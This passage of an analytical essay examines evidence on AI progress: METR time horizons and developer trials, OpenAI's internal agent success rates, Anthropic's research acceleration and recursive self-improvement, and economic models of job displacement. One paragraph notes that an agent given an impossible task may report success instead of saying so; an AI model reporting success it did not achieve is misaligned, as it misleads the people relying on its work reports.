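"Judgement" covers several skills, though, and AI is not behind on all of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models still look weak at deciding which goal is worth pursuing, a decision that gives very little feedback, whereas choosing the next experiment towards a fixed goal gives frequent feedback. The evidence for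 this weakness comes from one invented technique and one scholar's body of work, which is too little to say with confidence how weak the models are.

### Trials with software developers

A more direct way to measure AI's value at work is to let people use it on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare the times. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

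METR reported on a second round of its trial in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Both are probably underestimates, because many developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks to avoid working without AI, and AI presumably helps most on those tasks. METR decided to redesign the experiment and has also begun to estimate time savings from transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents.

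These trials are too old to show how much time the models of late 2026 save. But the first gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, and the second shows how hard it is to measure time saved once a tool is popular. METR also can't estimate time saved from time horizons alone. According to the January note, it would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

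### Inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on real work now comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time and what they produce. The widely reported result is that agents now finish 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

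Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap would correspond to a roughly sixteenfold difference in time horizon on a METR curve with the slope used earlier (β = 0.6). Both are technical work at one company, so even a single time horizon for "AI research" would miss a lot of variation between tasks.

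OpenAI's figures come from everyday use, not an experiment. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and sensible ones pick those an agent is likely to manage, so the success rate on all of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would presumably be lower than 46%. Some researchers also use up to $23,000 worth of computing on agents in a day, according to Udinmwen, and few employers would pay that much.

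Scoring is another difficulty. The Rundown AI pointed out that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier figures, which ran to August, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the 46% also leaves them out, and one task in five was uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. In the same earlier figures, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success with help may still be valuable, but the helper can't do other work while helping.

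Even so, a rise from 23% to 46% is large. On a METR curve with a β of 0.6, it corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the time horizon. Over the seven months from March to October, that would be one doubling every four months, about the same rate as on METR's own tasks. A change in what researchers delegated could have distorted this estimate, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks.

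### Naam's comparison

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the evidence very differently. Naam worked out 80% horizons from OpenAI's report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. He then estimated what METR's method would give for the same models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

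A second comparison used the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. That model's converted 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the earlier ratios of 33 and 41 were calculated from the same internal figures, the converted horizons in that comparison were between six and seven hours.

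The larger ratios are not very persuasive. METR's November update gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones. That suggests an 80% horizon of around eight hours, less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours. The conversion from the ECI may be unreliable at the top of the scale, where METR has few tasks to check it against. An estimate of six or seven hours is much more believable, so the ratios of 33 and 41 remain plausible.

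Part of the remaining gap comes from measuring at 80% success. Since OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon on delegated work is probably about two hours. A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on METR's tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, so the gap at 50% success is roughly sixteenfold, half of what it is at 80%. The gap narrows because success falls from 80% to 50% when METR's tasks get five times longer, while OpenAI's have to get about ten times longer for the same drop. Agents must therefore be failing on short real tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

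One candidate is impossible tasks, an objection that Naam's article takes up in an addendum. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there, or to use data that it has no permission to open. METR removes such tasks from its collection when it finds them, but an ordinary working day is full of them. If a share q of tasks is impossible and the agent completes a share p of the others, then

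measured success = (1 − q) × p

If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to score 80% overall. On a curve with a β of 0.6, an agent's 94% horizon is a fifth of its 80% horizon, so the measured 80% horizon would be a fifth of the real one, and a 33-fold gap would really be about sevenfold. The 50% horizon would shorten by only about a third. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent could score above 80%, and its 80% horizon would be effectively zero however able it was.

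Some of these failures should still count against the agent. A good employee who gets an impossible request says so and often suggests something else, so an agent that reports success instead has failed at part of the job.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. If an OpenAI researcher needs two hours for a task that would take a newcomer six, the task would count as three times as long in METR's data as in OpenAI's for this reason alone.

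Together, a fivefold effect from impossible tasks and a threefold effect from context would reduce the 33 to about two. Both effects are guesses, and the true ones could be much smaller. But they are plausible, so we can't treat Naam's ratios as a measure of how much METR exaggerates what AI can do. The ratios are better evidence that METR's horizons don't translate directly into hours of delegated work, as METR has long warned.

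One could also reply that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies and would show a smaller gap. That does little to explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's models only with its own. Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

### A lower level or slower growth?

In Naam's argument, the claim that the gap is widening matters most for long-run timing. A constant gap would only delay everything by a fixed period. For example, if horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but double just as often, real work is five doublings behind the benchmark, or a year and a half at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. But if they double more slowly, the delay keeps growing.

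The table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one work-week (40 hours), starting from either Naam's converted figure for OpenAI's models or the internal figure. The 12-month row only illustrates much slower growth.

| Doubling time | Months from 6.6 hours (converted from the ECI) | Months from 12 minutes (OpenAI's delegated work) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 | 28 |
| 7 months | 18 | 54 |
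| 12 months | 31 | 92 |

Even from the low starting point, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to AI that can dependably do week-long research tasks in early 2029, while a doubling time of 12 months delays this until mid-2034.

Naam's evidence for slow growth is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is short, and researchers probably changed what they delegated as the agents improved. For example, a researcher might give an agent ten easy tasks in June, of which it completes six. By October the agent completes nine out of ten easy tasks, so the researcher adds thirty harder ones, of which it completes nine. Its success rate has fallen from 60% to 45%, even though it has improved on the easy tasks and become useful on some hard ones. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a vague two-hour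 task is harder than a well-specified one.

The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such changes. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% as researchers became more ambitious, the measured horizon would fall by more than half. That would cancel about four months of progress at METR's rate, the full length of Naam's period.

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March, which also counts against a general slowdown. But Naam could be right about dependable work. Agents may be improving quickly at tasks they used to fail more often than not, while the last fifth of failures on short tasks hardly shrinks. This pattern would fit the small gains in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found in earlier models. It would also matter more for employment than the headline rate, because an employer can't easily do without the person who catches the failures.

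OpenAI could settle much of this with its own records. It could keep a fixed sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, remove the impossible ones and give the rest to each new model. Changes in what researchers delegate would then no longer affect the trend.

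## Will the next capability gains come faster or slower?

AI now speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, where outsiders have looked most closely. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that help from AI was probably the main reason. Time horizons may start to double more often than every 3.6 months if that help keeps growing, but they will double less often if chips, money or good ideas run short first.

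### What makes models better

Developers can make a model more capable by using more training compute (the calculation done while the model learns) or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. These gains multiply, so a company with four times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient can train a model that would once have taken twelve times the compute.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute, because researchers usually have to train test models to learn which ideas work. These experiments can use far more compute than training the models a company releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

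All of these inputs have grown fast. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year since about 2023. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and perhaps ten times as efficient each year across training as a whole.

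A feedback loop forms when better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which make AI better still. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because AI's help would then have to grow faster than the difficulty.

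Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. The loop sustains itself, without extra staff or chips, if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The second number, e, is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third, c, is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by 2.72 (one natural-log unit). It is about 6.5, so e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that e has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

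If algorithms become three times as efficient, the ECI rises by about seven points. At a 9% productivity gain per point, researchers would become about 1.9 times as productive. But finding the next threefold improvement equally quickly would take three times the effort, so AI's help alone would not keep up the pace. The company would still need more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that the 9% is uncertain and has probably been rising. It's also hard to tell from the speed of progress whether a company has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop similarly and finds that it can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that the pace will double again.

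### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

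The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in this result. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Some of the team disagreed.

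The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, since nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's speed-up came about a year earlier. Progress by the leading models on the public ECI has also sped up only slightly since GPT-5. Employers can buy the best model from any company, so the lower ratio is probably the better guide to the speed-up they have seen so far. Anthropic's own ratio may better show how heavy use of AI affects research, provided AI caused the speed-up.

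METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus on AI's share, so the 80% is best read as "probably more than half".

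Outsiders can't check that figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR kept control of its conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, so the redactions are unlikely to hide a contrary result, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of cause.

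The finding also bears on a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger precautions. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research could plausibly be the reason. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

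Anthropic may have been close to its early-warning threshold for months. In a public document in August, it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold.

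### One large model or a faster pace?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, previously its biggest. A larger model can score higher even if research has not sped up, and a company gets that gain only once.

Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year on the index, then gains 30. If 6 of the 30 points come from one unusually large model, the underlying pace is 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one. A forecast of another 30 points for the next year would probably be too high.

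Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public data can be read as a jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after it, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores do not rule out a jump followed by a more modest acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart on that assumption and got a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from Mythos. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled.

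METR's finding about training compute is some evidence against the jump, because a much larger model should have needed much more compute. But Anthropic could have used a lot of compute for Mythos and little for the Opus models around it, leaving the overall trend unchanged. With so few models and such wide error bars, the published scores are consistent with either explanation. An acceleration of about 1.6 would still be large. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

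### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. This speedup is called labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because more people get in one another's way.

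Suppose the two sources of capability, training compute and better algorithms, used to contribute equally to progress. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute 60%, they have to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts the speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

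The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labour)^w × (experiment compute)^(1 − w)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve m times as fast requires a labour uplift of m^(1/w). With equal weights (w = 0.5), a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires a four- to ninefold uplift in labour.

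| Labour's weight (w) | Uplift needed for 2× algorithms | For 2.5× | For 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The result depends heavily on a weight, w, that nobody has measured well. If w is 0.3, researchers would have to work 10 to 39 times as fast as they would unaided. Most of that range is hard to believe, so anyone who favours a low weight has reason to suspect that something other than AI caused much of the acceleration. Further uplift also brings less when w is low. Doubling researchers' speed again would raise algorithmic progress by 41% if w is 0.5, but by only 23% if it is 0.3.

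Cotra then raises the required uplift to account for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up. If each new improvement now takes 50% more labour than before, keeping the same pace requires an uplift of 9.4 instead of 6.3. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, though much higher or lower values are plausible.

The starting assumption matters as much as the weight. If the acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's all-developer comparison, and AI causes 80% of it, AI has made overall progress 1.32 times as fast. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, algorithms are then improving 1.64 times as fast, and the uplift at equal weights is only 2.7. The formula therefore gives an uplift anywhere from under threefold to tenfold, depending on which of METR's figures is used.

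### What AI contributes to research today

Direct estimates of labour uplift vary just as widely. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work, close to Cotra's tenfold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In METR's (2026) spring survey, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. People may complete many more tasks with AI, but the extra tasks are often ones that weren't worth doing before.

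Another clue is that Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply a labour uplift of more than two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Similar doubts go back at least to April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. METR's November findings make that scepticism harder to maintain, but they don't show that the staff were right.

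Anthropic has also estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Even if the August figure is right, it accounts for little of a tenfold uplift. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would get about 1.35 times as much done. Most of the uplift would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027, but it projects far ahead from a few months of steep growth, as judged by the models themselves.

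AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage in compute over the best human expert (interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

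This affects Cotra's calculation because getting 2.3 times as much out of each experiment is equivalent to having 2.3 times the chips. Suppose algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast and labour's weight is 0.5. Researchers would have to work 6.3 times as fast without better experiments but only 2.7 times as fast with them, and the lower figure is much easier to reconcile with the survey. But Anthropic's researchers may already choose experiments better than the 24 experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited, in which case the benefit would be smaller.

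TasteVal shows models reaching good results with much less compute, but no sign that their best results are improving any faster than before. The time models took to double their efficiency fell from about 14 months before December 2025 to three months recently. Their final scores, after using the full budget, still double about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores level off during a run, because a model that reaches the expert's result with half the compute may gain little from the other half.

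### What could slow progress down?

Training compute can't grow four- to fivefold a year indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. Those who expect acceleration can reply that better algorithms could make up the difference. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they give 13.5-fold growth. If compute stopped growing but algorithms improved threefold every four months, growth would be 27-fold a year. But the search for better algorithms has itself depended on growing compute. By one estimate, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that some of the progress comes from scale.

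Reinforcement learning may be reaching a similar limit. It caused much of the speed-up that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared. When it used only a small part of training compute, a developer could increase it tenfold by taking a little compute from elsewhere. dprkay suspects that its share is now too high to double again, in which case it can grow only as fast as total training compute. The arithmetic is sound, but companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how near the limit is. The slowdown that such a limit would cause hadn't appeared in METR's time horizons by November.

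Compute for experiments is the most disputed bottleneck. Cotra's formula assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce chips. If they can't, researchers who think a hundred times as fast will mostly spend their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could largely replace compute, and the other implied that it could hardly do so.

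Agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't grow a hundredfold twice unless it starts at 0.01% or less, so some of this year's gain in AI labour can't be repeated. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be the best available evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the details. Two of the economists behind the self-improvement paper were more cautious in a note for METR (2026). They didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

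Ideas also get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more researchers, and studies of software and AI have found the same pattern. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, if AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and research effort would have to grow ninefold a year to sustain that pace. If experiment compute only tripled each year and had the same weight as labour, effective labour would have to grow 27-fold a year. Hiring might triple it, and AI would have to supply the other factor of nine.

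Reports from Anthropic's staff imply the same growth rate. The uplift they reported rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in October, and tripling every six months means growing ninefold in a year. The two figures come from differently worded questions, so the match is probably luck. But it shows that the doubled pace might last only if uplift keeps rising about as fast as the most enthusiastic users say it has. If uplift stays at twelvefold, progress will slow again.

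AI's weak research judgement could set a firmer limit on the pace of gains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers and 50% for chance. This fits Hall and Myers's finding that AI is weak at choosing questions in political science. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

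If deciding what to work on takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with it, the uplift from AI can't exceed tenfold, even if everything else takes no time. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic may already be near that point. Proponents of acceleration can answer that people will keep supplying the judgement while AI does the rest, and that trying many more ideas makes each bad choice matter less. Both answers are reasonable while experiments take little time and compute, but when testing an idea requires a large training run, a poor choice still wastes weeks.

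Progress may also come in spurts, because AI helps more with some parts of AI research than with others. It helps most where results are quick to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and some of those gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% efficiency, which can at most become twice as fast. They also point out that the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. An AI company could therefore improve its algorithms faster every year without its models improving any faster than they do now at running a hospital ward or managing a sales team.

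## Would job losses arrive suddenly, gradually or not at all?

Steady progress in AI could cause job losses suddenly, gradually over decades or hardly at all. The evidence favours gradual change across office work as a whole, with a risk of sudden losses in occupations built around a few similar tasks. Much depends on how the tasks in a job fit together and how long employers take to trust AI and reorganise around it.

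### What happens to a job when AI takes over some of its tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a new technology takes over particular tasks and rarely a whole job. Restrepo's *Automation* describes two opposing effects on employment. Workers lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect), but production also gets cheaper, which can create more work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

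Whether automation adds or cuts jobs at a firm depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the lower price increases sales more than tenfold, the firm hires more workers.

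A rough formula covers the cases in between. Suppose AI makes each worker g times as productive and prices fall in proportion. If ε is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), sales grow by a factor of g^ε, and employment changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1). For example, doubling productivity cuts employment by 29% if ε is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and raises it by 41% if ε is 1.5. The same tool could therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another.

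Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Gans, gives the example of an accounting clerk. If software takes over the routine bookkeeping, the clerk's remaining work is more demanding and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do what is left, so wages may fall while employment rises.

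Measures of AI exposure leave all of this out, and many also ignore how long tasks take. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used method rates 44% of a massage therapist's tasks as exposed to AI because they involve things like treatment plans and records, but those tasks take up only about 16% of the therapist's working time. Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations rated most exposed, and analytical jobs tended to replace clerical ones.

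### The O-ring model

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a model in which such partial automation can benefit workers. The model describes production in which one badly done task can ruin everything else, and is named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

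The model multiplies the quality of all n tasks in a job to get its output. The quality of each task is a × t, where t is the hours the worker spends on it and a is the worker's skill. A worker who divides h hours equally among the tasks produces

(a × h/n)ⁿ

If the firm hands k of the tasks to machines of quality θ, the worker divides the same h hours among the other n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

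If a machine takes over one of a job's ten tasks and does it exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 11% more time on each of the other nine. Output rises 2.6-fold by this formula, because the nine 11% improvements multiply. Output would rise slightly even if the machine did its task only 40% as well as the worker had. These numbers are illustrative and surely too large, since a lawyer with twice as long to think about a contract won't write one that is twice as good. But some increase is plausible. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise a worker's income, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

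A worker's last remaining task is harder to take over, because a person who spends the whole day on it does it very well, but automating it saves the firm the entire wage. Imas asks what a firm would gain by spending $10 million to automate one task. If the worker still has nineteen others to do, the firm has to keep paying the worker, so it saves the wage only when no other tasks are left. Employers may therefore show little interest in automating a task for years and then invest heavily once it is the last one. A reader commenting on Imas's article concludes that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

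Adoption can also come in jumps before that point. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt several tools at once, even when the tools improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, 2026) find evidence that AI tends to carry out consecutive steps. AI is used less in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered among steps done by people, presumably because each handover takes time.

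Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A consultant does research, analyses data, prepares slides and looks after clients, so automating the slides leaves plenty to do. A long-haul driver mostly drives, so a reliable self-driving truck could replace much of the job in one step. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living.

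Similar reasoning applies to the whole economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages first rise as automation spreads, then peak and fall, even though output keeps growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that total labour income could collapse while average pay in the remaining human jobs holds up or even rises. Few of those jobs would be left, so high pay in them would not prove that workers in general are safe.

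Some models suggest that the last human tasks could take decades to automate. In Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" model, summarised by Princeton (2026), AI may eventually produce explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay, because the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back the rest. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that if automation becomes complete, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law in the long run. Under a simple power law, that share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, for example from 40% after ten years to 20% after twenty and 10% after forty. Both models assume that some tasks remain hard for machines, so these delays would not occur if AI research sped up enough to make those tasks automatable within a few years.

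### Will new work appear?

Even if AI takes over most of today's tasks, people may find others, as most have before. The economist David Autor told MIT News that about six in ten present jobs didn't exist in 1940. According to MIT, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work also tends to pay better than older kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that this is because new work requires new expertise, which is scarce at first.

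Job losses usually come before the new jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) examines American firms during the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million on balance. By 1998, firms that had started since 1978 accounted for 42% of all payroll jobs. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms were already falling behind by 1982. The compensating growth at newer firms came later, and the estimates of it are too imprecise to show how much of the loss it made up.

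Economists also disagree about how fast new work appears, even on whether it sped up or slowed down in the 1990s. Esposito and Zhang report two estimates of the share of Americans working in job titles added during the previous decade. Between 1990 and 2000, the share rose from 3.8% to 11.4% in one estimate but fell from 8.2% to 4.4% in the other, which uses different catalogues of jobs. With this much disagreement about the past, any precise rate of job creation predicted for the 2030s is unreliable.

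The bigger doubt is that AI may break this pattern. A mechanical telephone switch couldn't learn the clerical jobs that replaced operating, but a general-purpose AI model might learn a new kind of work as quickly as people do. If so, expertise in that work wouldn't stay scarce, and the higher pay wouldn't last. History is therefore a good reason to expect some new work, but a weaker reason to expect enough to make up for the jobs lost. Autor thinks it is too soon to tell how AI will affect the workplace, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*.

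### Ten tasks that must all succeed

Reliability also matters more than it seems to, because the success rates of individual tasks multiply. Suppose a day's work consists of ten tasks, all of which must succeed, and an agent's failures are independent. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and a working year of 250 days.

| Success rate on each task | Chance that all ten succeed | Days a year with at least one failure |
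|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 100 |
| 99% | 90% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2 or 3 |

An employer using the first agent needs somebody to check its work every day, but one using the last might not. The agents' success rates differ by less than five percentage points, so a small improvement could remove the need to employ that person.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that when an agent already gets nearly every step right, small gains in accuracy greatly increase the length of task it can finish. If every step has the same chance of success, an agent that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, nearly 700.

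In some ways, errors matter less in real work than in this calculation, because agents can notice and repair their own mistakes and their failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. But the calculation still roughly shows how reliable agents must be before people can stop checking their work.

### A rising tide

The best evidence across many occupations comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then had GPT-5 write realistic examples of these tasks, and tested models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on them.

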